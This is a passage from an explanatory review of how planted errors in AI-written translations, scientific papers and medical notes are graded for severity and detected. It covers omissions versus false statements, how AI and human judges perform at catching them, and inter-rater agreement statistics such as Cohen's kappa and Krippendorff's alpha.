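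A translation that Xu and colleagues discuss has the same problem. It says "Chinese citizens are becoming more and more convenient to apply for visas", when it should say that applying for visas is becoming more convenient for Chinese citizens. The researchers class this as a severe error because it completely alters the meaning, and the human raters also penalised it heavily. Yet most readers would work out what the writer meant, and the error seems unlikely to change anyone's decision about a visa.

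The opposite can happen when a program processes the output. "The total is $17" and "The total is seventeen dollars" mean the same thing, but a payment program that expects digits may reject the second.

A follow-up system replaced entailment with a measure of how well the changed words fit. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *SESCORE2*, took sentences from collections of translations, so each sentence came with its original in another language. For an insertion or replacement, they hid the changed words and had a model estimate how likely those words were, given the original and the rest of the edited sentence. If the l changed words are m₁ to m_l, the original is t and the edited sentence with those words hidden is y, then:

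p = [P(m₁ | t, y) + … + P(m_l | t, y)] ÷ l

The error is minor if p is at least 0.1 and major otherwise. In the researchers' example, a Chinese sentence means "I like dogs" and the planted error changes "dogs" to "cats". A model that can see the Chinese sentence will give "cats" a low probability, which makes the error major. For deletions, they based severity on how distinctive the missing words are, so dropping "of" is penalized less than dropping a rare noun.

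The likelihood rule can also give the wrong grade. "Hounds" would be a reasonable translation of the Chinese word, but a model might assign it such a low probability that it would count as a major error. Conversely, a wrong word that fits its surroundings well may count as minor. Such words are also harder for a rater to notice, so this measure of severity partly measures subtlety.

Adding the severity rules improved agreement with human scores by about 7% on news and 18% on talks. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no widely accepted way exists to check whether the severity labels are right. The available translations with human markings often contain several errors in a sentence, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one.

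### Breaking a claim

For a scientific paper, the outcome that matters most is usually whether its main claims still hold. In FLAWS, a collection of planted errors that Xi and colleagues released in November 2025, a model lists a paper's main claims that evidence could prove false. For each claim, the model then writes an error that undermines it, changing one or more passages so that the paper still reads smoothly.

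One example alters a paper about dishonest peer reviewers who try to review one another's papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they want, and a formula combines the bid with a score for how well the reviewer's expertise matches the paper. The paper claims that colluding reviewers can get up to 30% of the papers they are after undetected. A bid doubles the combined score in the original formula but adds only 0.1 in the altered one. With a match score of 0.52, the average in one of the paper's datasets, the combined score is 0.26 without a bid. A bid raises it to 0.52 under the original formula but only to 0.36 under the altered one. A bid that weak would often fail to secure the paper, so the described method no longer supports the 30% figure.

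The altered paper still reports 30%, the figure the real experiment found, so it resembles version 4, where a wrong step comes before a correct total. The method described no longer supports the result, but nobody reran the experiment with the weaker bid to see how far the figure would fall. The model was also told to plant an error that "undermines or weakens" the claim, so the error could damage the claim without overturning it.

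Xi and colleagues began with 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference. They had two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5, plant errors separately, and then removed most of the errors in stages:

| Errors remaining after each stage | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the errors | 4,025 | 9,154 | 13,179 |
| Removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 | 13,113 |
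| Removing errors that the model thinks are easy to find | 3,373 | 1,722 | 5,095 |
| Removing edits that do not match the paper's text | 2,971 | 1,358 | 4,329 |
| Removing errors that the model finds when it searches | 1,560 | 632 | 2,192 |
| Removing papers that fail to convert to PDF | 1,287 | 468 | 1,755 |
| Choosing one error per paper | 448 | 265 | 713 |

A fresh copy of the model that had written each error checked for invalid ones, meaning edits whose wording openly identified them as errors, edits that only pointed out an existing weakness in the paper, and edits that introduced no real flaw. This check removed only 66 of 13,179 errors. A model may be too ready to accept errors written by the same model, so the human check is stronger evidence.

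For that check, three graduate-level machine learning researchers examined the errors in 29 papers, and two of them judged each paper independently. They agreed that all 29 of Gemini's errors and 28 of GPT 5's were valid scientific errors. In a larger set of 59 papers that included these, 53 of Gemini's errors and 57 of GPT 5's were valid. The invalid edits restated an assumption, reworded a simplification or drew attention to a limitation already in the paper. All six of Gemini's invalid errors were in the 30 papers outside the smaller set, so checking only the smaller set would have missed them.

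These are good results, but the annotators judged whether each edit was a valid scientific error, not whether it invalidated the claim it targeted. A reviewer could recognise the changed bidding formula as a mistake and still think the paper's main conclusion would hold.

The two filters for easy errors accounted for most of the removals, and they favor subtle errors. The model first removed errors that it predicted another model would find more than about a fifth of the time. A fresh copy of the model then searched the altered paper, and Xi and colleagues discarded any error it found. Removing easy errors makes sense, because a test that every rater passes cannot rank them. Litvak had to replace a first set of planted errors for this reason, and made the new ones subtler, partly by deleting text.

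Filtering out the easy errors may change severity, which is meant to stay fixed because every error targets a key claim. When Xi and colleagues checked by hand which errors had been filtered out, they found methods that obviously could not work and contradictions of well-known principles. Some of these would probably have damaged a paper more than the subtle errors that remained. The filters also changed the mix of errors. Implementation errors, such as using the wrong algorithm, made up 24% of GPT 5's errors after the validity check but only 6% of those in the final collection.

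Ebadian and colleagues also removed items that a panel of models found easy, but they treated this as separate from their validity checks. Researchers can therefore test raters on the valid items before and after the easy ones are removed, and see how much of a low score comes from selecting difficult items.

GPT 5 did best of the five models that Xi and colleagues tested in late 2025, finding 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses per paper and 9.0% with one. A guess counted as correct if it pointed to a relevant passage, even if the model's explanation was wrong. Relevant passages included others in the paper that the error affected, such as a statement of the 30% result in the example about dishonest reviewers. The detection rates may therefore overstate how often a model understood what was wrong.

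The planted errors were all supposed to break a key claim, but they differed considerably in how hard they were to find. All five models found fewer of GPT 5's errors than of Gemini's. GPT 5 itself found 44.0% of Gemini's and 30.9% of its own. GPT 5 may write subtler errors, or it may have been stricter about removing easy ones, since its first filter kept 19% of its valid errors while Gemini's kept 84%.

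Newer models have scored higher on other collections. In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of the errors planted in 24 papers when it worked within their review system, and 59.8% when they simply asked it for a review. But they had not filtered out errors that models found easy, and their system averaged 19 comments per paper, while FLAWS allowed ten guesses. The rise from 39.1% to 71.6% therefore reflects easier errors and more attempts as well as better models.

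## Are omissions graded and caught differently from false statements?

A rater can check a false statement directly. If an answer gives a box's weight as 3 kg, for example, the rater can compare that figure with the question. An omission leaves nothing in the text to check, so the rater first has to know what the answer should contain. Raters who disagree about that will also disagree about whether anything is missing.

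Suppose someone shortens the answer to "The total is $17." Compared with the clean version, it lacks the weight, the working and the note on currency. Compared with a checklist of what the customer asked for, it lacks only the note. A colleague who checks only whether the customer can now pay the right amount would find nothing missing.

### Standards for what should be there

Graders often identify omissions by comparing the AI's output with a reference answer. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written advice for patients leaving hospital, defines an omission as clinically important information that was in the reference text, was necessary for safe care and is absent from the AI's version. Because the information must be necessary, not every small difference counts as an error.

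But a reference can also have gaps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, averaging 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in the first collection. If an AI's note leaves out the same fact as the reference, comparing the two will not reveal the omission.

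Fox and colleagues therefore used the source document as their standard. A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models checked the list, and the researchers counted any listed fact missing from the note as an omission. This standard is definite, but it is stricter than good medical practice, which allows a concise note to leave out some of what the patient said.

Experts can also list the required content in advance. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems' advice on 100 cases based on primary care doctors' written questions to specialists. For each case they listed possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as a commission.

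Such a list defines what counts as an omission before anyone reads the AI's advice, but it also reflects the panel's idea of a complete reply. Many of the omissions that Wu and colleagues counted concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a primary care doctor might not have treated as part of the question. Their automated grader also often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it.

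Researchers can also ask experts to look for omissions without giving them a list. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. These comments cover only the omissions the physicians noticed, and someone who doesn't know the full record is unlikely to notice one.

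### Planting an omission by deletion

Planting an omission can require more than deleting text. In version 5 of the answer about the boxes, the researcher has to delete the words about delivery and also lower the total to $12. Deleting only the words would leave the correct total of $17, and the omission would be local instead of answer-changing.

Deleting words can also create a false statement. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted errors in Chinese hospital reports on emergency scans. They count "fracture" in place of "no fracture" as an omission. By the definitions used here it is a commission, because the report now asserts an injury that the patient does not have. A rater may be able to catch it by comparing the sentence with the rest of the report.

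Conversely, deleting a statement does not always remove the fact from the note. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the listed facts in their clean notes appeared in more than one place, as did about half of the critical facts that an AI could plausibly get wrong. The researchers tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and a panel of models approved only 71 of the results. Most of the others failed because the fact was still in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A collection of only complete removals would therefore contain too many facts that a note states just once.

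For this reason the researchers kept partial removals too and recorded what remained. Of the 293 omissions in their main test, 150 were complete, 86 left a fragment of the deleted statement and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. A note with a full restatement may or may not contain an error, depending on how much of it the reader reads. For example, a doctor who checks only the list of allergies would miss one mentioned under another heading, which reading the whole note would reveal.

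### Marking a gap and judging its severity

Translation evaluators usually highlight the faulty words, but when something is omitted, there are no words to highlight. In Error Span Annotation, a method developed by Kocmi and colleagues, the word [MISSING] therefore follows every translation. An evaluator who notices a gap highlights that word and grades the omission minor or major, like any other error. The researchers chose this over marking the untranslated words in the original because they wanted a method that would also work for translations of audio and video. Raters who write comments don't need a marker, so the critiques in the study by Saunders and colleagues could point out content missing from a summary.

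The marker records that something is missing and how serious the loss is, but not what is missing or where. A translation can still lose most of its score for an omission. In training exercises, evaluators learn to score translations of a German sentence that means "The dog ran outside." "The dog stayed inside" gets 20 points out of 100, and "The walked outside", which omits the dog, gets only 5. The comparison is not exact, because "The walked outside" also has a slightly wrong verb, an error that loses 20 points in another exercise.

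In the real ratings, segments with more omissions got lower scores. The correlation between the number of omissions and the score was −0.45, compared with −0.52 for major errors and −0.20 for minor ones. Since an omission can be major or minor, these figures do not show whether evaluators penalise omissions more or less than false statements of the same severity.

An automatic rule needs some other way to judge a gap. SEScore2 measures how distinctive each deleted word is by its TF-IDF weight, which is high for a word that is frequent in the text at hand but rare in a large collection of texts. A common form is:

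weight = (uses of the word in the text) × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

Xu and colleagues grade a deletion by the highest weight among the deleted words, calling it minor if that weight is below 1 and major otherwise. They use the highest weight rather than the average because losing one important word can change the meaning, however many unimportant words are deleted with it. They used 50 handmade examples to help set the threshold. For a version trained only on deletions, adding these grades raised the correlation with human scores by 52% on news and 81% on talks.

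The rule is likely to fail on short, common words, although the researchers did not test this. Suppose 900 of 1,000 medical reports contain "no" and 20 contain "sinuses". With natural logarithms and one use of each word, "no" has a weight of log(1000 ÷ 900), or about 0.1, and "sinuses" has log(1000 ÷ 20), or about 3.9. Deleting "no" from "no fracture" would count as minor, while deleting a passing remark about healthy sinuses would count as major.

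The rule also doesn't consider whether the text repeats the deleted fact. Like the entailment rule, it would probably give the missing delivery fee and the missing note on currency the same grade, since "delivery" and "dollars" are both fairly distinctive words.

### How serious are omissions?

Omissions make up a large share of the errors in AI-written medical text, but they are not necessarily severe. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written consultation notes in which omissions accounted for 54% to 86% of errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found invented and missing information in summaries of 100 hospital visits, but individual errors had low potential for harm on average.

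The strongest evidence that omissions can be severe comes from Wu and colleagues, who studied errors that AI systems made on their own, not planted ones. Their scale treats omissions and commissions symmetrically, so leaving out an action rated 9 is as severe as recommending one rated 1. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. Depending on the AI system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

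Omissions can account for 80% of severe errors even if an omission is less likely than a commission to be severe. Suppose an AI system leaves out 90 things it should have mentioned, 8 of them vital, and gives 10 pieces of bad advice, 2 of them dangerous. Omissions make up 80% of the severe errors, but only 9% of the omissions are severe, compared with 20% of the bad advice. The 80% figure also depends on how many essential actions the experts listed and how strictly the grader read the advice.

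### Could omission bias lower the labels?

People may grade omissions too leniently because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by doing nothing as less bad than equal harm caused by acting. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied this bias in 1990 with hypothetical vaccination decisions. Participants were reluctant to vaccinate a child if the vaccine could cause death, even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child.

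A clinician with the same bias might give a lower severity grade to a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy than to one that wrongly states "no known allergies", although either could lead a doctor to prescribe the drug. But this is an inference from experiments on choices and moral judgements. A severity scale measures harm rather than blame, so a clinician could excuse the omission and still rate both errors as equally harmful.

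A lower grade for the missing allergy might be correct, because a doctor who finds no entry has more reason to ask the patient than one who reads "no known allergies." To isolate the bias, a researcher would need to compare omissions with false statements that have the same likely consequences, including the same chance that someone corrects them in time. Neither Fox and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues made that comparison. Wu and colleagues may have reduced the bias by asking physicians directly how much harm leaving out an action could do. If some bias remained, omissions would account for an even larger share of the severe errors than they reported.

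### What automated judges miss

Evidence on detection is more direct. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges a transcript and a note to score, then compared each flawed note's score with that of its clean version. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. They tested eight simple judges that differed in what they checked, how they answered and how many times they were asked. These judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 on false or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

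In normal use, a judge has no clean version to compare against and has to decide whether to flag a single note. The table shows results for two of the simple judges and for two methods that start by listing the facts in the transcript. The last two columns give detection and false-alarm rates for single notes.

| Judge | Pairs: false statements | Pairs: omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
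|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge, giving a score | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple judge, answering yes or no | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate check for each listed fact | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts, then scores | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The researchers' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for a judge to point to. They cite earlier experiments in which models found removed text much more easily when a placeholder marked each gap. Medical notes can't be marked this way for a judge, because whoever placed the markers would already need to know what was missing. Asking whether each listed fact is present gives the judge something specific to look for.

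A smaller test supports this explanation. Giving a simple judge the list of facts, but still asking for one overall score, raised its result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. That gain is no larger than the usual variation between runs of the best simple judge. Judging each fact on a similar list separately gave 0.79. In the table, the method that checks each fact separately also did worse on false statements than on omissions, presumably because it does not look for invented facts. The gap between the two types of error therefore depends at least partly on the judge's task.

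Changing the instructions helped less. One judge, which the researchers use in their own commercial evaluations, was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction lowered its detection rate for omissions from 16.4% to 13.1%, while telling it to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes under all three versions of the instructions.

Omissions were especially hard to find when the note still stated the removed fact elsewhere. The best simple judge scored only 0.53 on these omissions, compared with 0.69 when the fact was removed completely. Its scores varied somewhat less with severity, from 0.68 for critical facts to 0.57 for peripheral ones.

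These figures may not apply to every AI judge. The simple judges could not reason before answering, and letting one of them do so raised its result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A simple judge based on Google's Gemini detected about 20% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate below 4%, which is poor but better than chance. The successful methods also resemble how the researchers planted the errors, since both start with a list of facts from the transcript. A separately written method of the same kind ranked pairs about as well, so this resemblance probably does not explain the whole improvement.

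### Radiology reports and human reviewers

Automated judges do better when they can compare a report with a complete version of it. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had a model plant one, two or three errors in a radiology report by adding false findings or removing real ones. AI judges then compared the altered report with the original. The judges found most of the false findings, but they undercounted the missing ones when a report lacked more than one.

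The researchers used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, to measure how well the judges' error counts tracked the number of errors planted. Tau was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones. On errors that radiologists had marked in ordinary AI-written reports, the judges matched the experts about equally well for both types, with a tau of 0.52 to 0.59. The gap on planted errors may therefore come partly from how they were planted. For instance, if the model removed two related findings, a judge might reasonably count them as one omission.

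Shen and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 and twelve radiologists on 100 emergency reports, half of which had planted errors. With instructions alone, the model caught 3 of the 12 omissions. It caught all 12 when its prompt also included six sample reports. Two residents (doctors in specialist training) caught 6 and 5. The paper's abstract gives the lower resident score as 25%, but 5 out of 12 is 42%. A senior radiologist caught 11, but a lead of one omission out of 12 is weak evidence that the model is better.

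The model's task was also easier than checking a note against a long transcript, because its instructions defined an omission as a mismatch between two parts of the same report, such as a lesion that appears in the detailed findings but not in the summary. The model could therefore use the fact's other mention to detect the omission, whereas in the consultation notes a second mention made the omission harder to detect.

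Unlike the AI judges, human reviewers in two studies caught omissions about as often as other errors. Summing Shen and colleagues' counts across all twelve radiologists gives 89 catches out of 144 for omissions (61.8%) and 60 out of 96 for wrongly inserted or substituted words (62.5%). Fox and colleagues cite another study, of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. But they did not measure how many of their own planted omissions people would catch, so it is unknown whether human reviewers would do better than the AI judges on the same notes.

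## Who assigns the severity label, and how far do judges agree?

A study needs a severity label for each error before it can report how many serious errors a rater caught. In the studies described so far, the label came from whoever planted the error, a written rule, a panel of experts or a language model. Each source has its own bias, and even two experts with the same instructions often label the same error differently.

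### Four sources of labels

The person or model that plants an error knows exactly what changed and what the change was meant to do. This makes the severity label easy to assign, but it reflects the error's intended effect, which may differ from its actual effect. Xi and colleagues told models to undermine the key claims of scientific papers, and nobody reran the experiments to see whether the claims still held.

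People who write flaws can also misjudge how bad others will find them. *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on picture captions in which readers minded a wrong colour more than a wrong type of clothing. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that a shirt's colour matters less than the fact that it is a shirt. They correctly predicted that a wrong gender would bother people more than a wrong age.

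A written rule gives the same error the same label every time, but this consistency is no evidence that the labels are right, because the rule doesn't account for anything its author left out. The entailment rule of Xu and colleagues, for example, would penalise the missing delivery fee and the missing note on currency equally on every run.

Experts can take context into account, such as the fact that aspirin is an ordinary painkiller for most adults but can be dangerous for a child. However, they differ in how bad an error must be before they call it serious. They also usually see the error under conditions that no rater will have. The clinicians who reviewed planted errors for *When Rubrics Fail* saw the original and altered answers together, with the changed words highlighted. An error may look worse this way than it would to someone reading the answer for the first time.

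A model can label thousands of errors, but it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the automated grader under test. Suppose neither has learned that a certain drug is unsafe in pregnancy. The labelling model marks an error about that drug as harmless, the grader passes it, and the study records no serious miss.

The clinicians' review also gives a rough check on a model's labels, because a model had already judged that each planted error could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or management. The clinicians disagreed with that judgment in about a fifth of their reviews.

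### Raw agreement and chance

The simplest measure of agreement between two judges is raw agreement:

pₒ = errors that both judges give the same label ÷ all errors judged

The percentage of errors on which judges agree can be high even when they are guessing. Suppose two judges each call 90% of errors serious, choosing at random. On average, they will both say "serious" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the errors and "not serious" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

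Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It uses each judge's label frequencies to calculate the agreement expected by chance, pₑ. For each label, one multiplies the share of errors to which the first judge gives that label by the share to which the second judge gives it, and then adds up the products. Kappa is then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

The top of the fraction is the actual agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything lower. The two guessing judges would score about 0, despite agreeing on 82% of the errors.

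Lommel, Popović and Burchardt point out in *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation* that kappa may understate agreement because it corrects for chance, and it is debatable whether judges choose at random when they are unsure.

### Twelve clinicians and 117 pairs of answers

The correction makes a large difference to the clinician review in *When Rubrics Fail*, a September 2026 study of the checklists used to grade medical AI answers. Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two senior physiotherapists and a clinical pharmacist) judged whether errors could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They reviewed 117 pairs of answers, nine for each of 13 types of error, and two reviewers judged each pair independently.

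The reviewers answered yes in 188 of 234 reviews (80.3%) and agreed on 81 of the 117 pairs (69.2%). These totals imply that both reviewers said yes in 76 pairs, both said no in 5, and they disagreed in 36. The last column below shows what to expect if each reviewer had said yes at random 80.3% of the time.

| Verdicts | Pairs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 76 | 75.5 |
| One yes, one no | 36 | 37.0 |
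| Both no | 5 | 4.5 |

The two columns are almost the same. Chance agreement is 0.803² + 0.197² = 68.4%, so:

κ = (0.692 − 0.684) ÷ (1 − 0.684) ≈ 0.03

One reviewer's verdict was almost no help in predicting the other's. When one answered no, the other also answered no 22% of the time (10 of 46), barely above the 20% rate of no answers across all reviews.

Kappa is so low partly because the labels are skewed. When nearly all the labels are the same, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. If the reviewers had answered yes and no equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same raw agreement of 69.2% would have given a kappa of 0.38.

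Single types of error show this more clearly. For missed contraindications, where the answer recommends a treatment that is unsafe for the patient, the reviewers agreed on eight of nine pairs, yet kappa is −0.06. For wrong doses, the reviewers answered yes in all 18 reviews. Chance agreement is then 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, and this undefined result doesn't mean the reviewers were unreliable about doses.

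The skew came from the study's design. A model had already removed errors that seemed unlikely to affect diagnosis or management, so the clinicians saw few harmless ones. A sample with more misspellings and other trivial flaws would probably have produced a higher kappa, even with the same reviewers and standards.

The paper does not report an overall kappa for the 117 pairs. Cohen's kappa assumes that the same two judges label everything, but here the reviewers changed from pair to pair. Computing it would mean choosing arbitrarily which reviewer in each pair was "first", and the researchers found that this choice alone could turn kappa from positive to negative for several types of error. Fleiss' kappa avoids the problem by pooling everyone's labels to estimate chance agreement, as in the calculation above.

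The paper gives Fleiss' kappa for nine of the 13 types, those in which the altered answer gives a directly wrong fact or instruction. These types cover 81 pairs. Raw agreement on them was 84%, and kappa was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.57. The researchers prefer raw agreement because it is more stable than kappa, which is true, but chance alone would give 77% agreement on these pairs.

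The other four types were invented evidence, overconfidence, an unsupported additional diagnosis and over-triage (urging emergency care for someone who does not need it). Reviewers agreed on only 36% of these pairs, although chance would give 55%, so kappa is about −0.41. With only 36 pairs, this may be partly random variation, or many pairs may have combined a strict reviewer with a lenient one. These four types had the lowest agreement of the 13, so if the researchers separated them after seeing the results, the 84% agreement on the other nine is somewhat inflated.

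One of the split verdicts concerned an answer about hair transplants. The planted error was an invented study cited to support a correct survival rate for transplanted hair. A physiotherapist answered no, because the answer had already set out the risks and benefits and the citation did not directly change the patient's care. A doctor answered yes, because the invented evidence might make a patient more willing to consent to treatment. Both knew the citation was false, but they disagreed about what a patient would do after reading it.

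With this much disagreement, the share of errors counted as consequential also depends on how a researcher combines the verdicts. If both reviewers must say yes, as in the unanimity rule that Wu and colleagues used for severe errors, 76 of the 117 errors (65%) count. If one yes is enough, 112 (96%) count. The published 80.3% is the share of individual reviews in which the reviewer said yes.

The review is therefore good evidence that most of these errors could matter to a patient, but a poor basis for deciding which ones do not.

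### Ordered levels and larger panels

The clinicians had only two labels. With three or more ordered levels, some disagreements are worse than others. Calling an answer-changing error local is a smaller mistake than calling it cosmetic, but unweighted kappa counts both disagreements equally.

Weighted kappa takes the distance into account. Number the levels 1 for cosmetic, 2 for local and 3 for answer-changing. Let oᵢⱼ be the share of errors that the first judge puts at level i and the second at level j, and let eᵢⱼ be the share expected by chance. With a penalty wᵢⱼ for each combination of levels:

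κ_w = 1 − (sum of wᵢⱼ × oᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of wᵢⱼ × eᵢⱼ)

The penalty is 0 when the judges agree. When they disagree, it is usually how many levels apart their labels are (linear weights) or the square of that number (squared weights).

Suppose two pairs of judges each grade twelve errors, and every judge puts four at each of three levels. Both pairs agree on eight errors. Pair A's four disagreements are all between neighbouring levels, while pair B's are all between cosmetic and answer-changing.

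| Measure | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 67% | 67% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Weighted kappa, squared | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Pair A is clearly the better choice for a researcher who wants labels that separate dangerous errors from cosmetic ones, and only the weighted measures favour it. But the size of its lead depends on the penalties someone chooses, much as a translation score depends on whether a major error is set at 5 or 10 points, so a weighted kappa means little unless its weights are reported too.

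Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of judges, including panels where some judges skip some errors. It compares two averages:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different judges gave the same error. Dₑ is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole collection, whichever errors they belong to. The researcher chooses a distance measure that suits the scale, so alpha can also treat the severity levels as ordered.

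For the clinicians, the distance is 0 if two answers match and 1 otherwise. Dₒ is the share of pairs whose answers differ, 36 ÷ 117 = 0.308. Dₑ is the probability that two reviews drawn at random from the 234 differ, (2 × 188 × 46) ÷ (234 × 233) = 0.317. Alpha is then 1 − 0.308 ÷ 0.317, or about 0.03, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

### How far translators agree

Judges usually agree only modestly when they use MQM, a framework for marking and grading translation errors. Lommel and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in 150 sentences for each of four language pairs, and compared the marks word by word. Kappa averaged 0.30 and ranged from 0.18 to 0.36. The translators also differed in how many errors they marked, with one marking 98 and another 255 in the same 150 translations from Spanish to English.

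Some of this disagreement comes from the strict comparison. In one Spanish sentence, two translators found the same two types of error but highlighted slightly different words, which gave a kappa of 0.53. Comparing only the error types would give perfect agreement.

Klubička and colleagues therefore compared whole sentences. Their two annotators, who sometimes discussed difficult cases, reached a kappa of 0.64 on whether a sentence contained any error and 0.51 on which types it contained. Kappa was at or near zero for rare types such as misspellings, as expected with such skewed labels. Agreement was also lower for better translations. On whether a sentence contained any error, kappa was 0.80 for the oldest of the three translation methods but 0.51 for the newest, perhaps because the newest method's mistakes were subtler and more open to debate.

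Judges still disagree after training. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave their expert annotators two practice rounds with feedback, then measured agreement on eight sets of translations and, for comparison, on the 2020 and 2021 data from the annual WMT competition.

| Data | What had to match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Lommel and colleagues | Error type, word by word | 0.18 to 0.36 |
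| Klubička and colleagues | Any error in the sentence | 0.64 |
| Klubička and colleagues | Error types in the sentence | 0.51 |
| Yan and colleagues, eight sets | Annotations of each segment | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| WMT 2020 and 2021, English–German | Annotations of each segment | 0.21 and 0.23 |

The eight sets have an average kappa of 0.35. The paper's average of 0.32 also includes the two WMT sets. Krippendorff's alpha for the marked passages was higher, ranging from 0.44 to 0.88 across the eight sets, so the measured agreement here also depends on the statistic and the unit.

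None of these figures isolates disagreement about severity. Two translators can disagree about whether something is an error, where it is, what type it is and how bad it is, and a low kappa may reflect any of these. Freitag and colleagues provide less direct evidence that standards differ. Among their six trained professionals for English–German, the harshest gave 45% more penalty points on average than the most lenient. For Chinese–English the gap was 79%. Each translator rated a different selection of documents, which may explain part of these gaps, although the workload was roughly balanced.

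The experiment on Error Span Annotation, the two-level method from Kocmi and colleagues, comes closer to measuring severity alone. It also included professionals using MQM. Two months later, the researchers asked the same people to annotate the same translations again. The MQM annotators marked an overlapping passage for only 29% of the errors they had marked the first time. For 17% of the original errors, they also gave the same severity.

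When annotators marked the same place again, they repeated their own severity label about 58% of the time (16.9 ÷ 29.3). About two-thirds of all MQM marks were minor and one-third major, and two random labels in those proportions would match 56% of the time. The comparison is rough because errors that people mark twice may include a larger share of major ones. Still, it gives little reason to treat one annotator's "major" label as a reliable measure of an error's severity.

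Two groups of annotators can report the same mix of severities and still disagree about most individual errors. The new group of MQM annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original group had marked 3.37 on the same translations, yet both groups called 33% of their errors major.

Error Span Annotation did better on most measures. The table compares people's repeated work with their own earlier work, and the work of different groups with each other. The first row shows the correlation between scores, and the other rows show how often annotators marked errors in the same segments.

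| Measure | Same person: ESA | Same person: MQM | Different groups: ESA | Different groups: MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Minor errors | 71% | 66% | 68% | 44% |
| Major errors | 83% | 82% | 85% | 63% |

Under both methods, people were more consistent about segments with major errors than about those with minor ones. The paper describes Error Span Annotation as better on every measure, but when the same person repeated the work, the rank correlation was higher for MQM (0.21) than for Error Span Annotation (0.15). The comparison between groups is also uneven, because both Error Span Annotation groups used the same software, while the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in different orders.

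### Which mistake in a caption is worst?

Picture captions allow a cleaner test, because the researcher can fix the place and size of the error. Van Miltenburg and colleagues took seven photographs of people and wrote four faulty Chinese captions for each, with the wrong gender, age, type of clothing or colour of clothing. Each differed from the correct caption by a single character. The 61 participants saw the photograph with both captions and rated the faulty one from 0 to 100. The researchers treated a lower rating as a sign of a more severe error.

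In a similar experiment, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, brought 25 university students into a laboratory. The students rated some faulty captions alongside the photograph alone and others alongside the correct caption alone. The average ratings were as follows, with those for 2025 calculated from the researchers' statistical model:

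| Error | 2020: photograph and correct caption | 2025: photograph only | 2025: correct caption only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of clothing | 36.5 | 32.7 | 38.5 |
| Gender | 41.0 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| Type of clothing | 45.9 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.6 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

Both the 2020 and 2025 groups rated colour and gender errors as worse than type and age errors. Colour errors got the lowest ratings in 2020 and gender errors the lowest in 2025, but the gap between them in 2020 was not statistically significant, so the results conflict less than the rankings suggest. Type and age also changed places, but in 2025 the difference between them was significant only when people saw no photograph.

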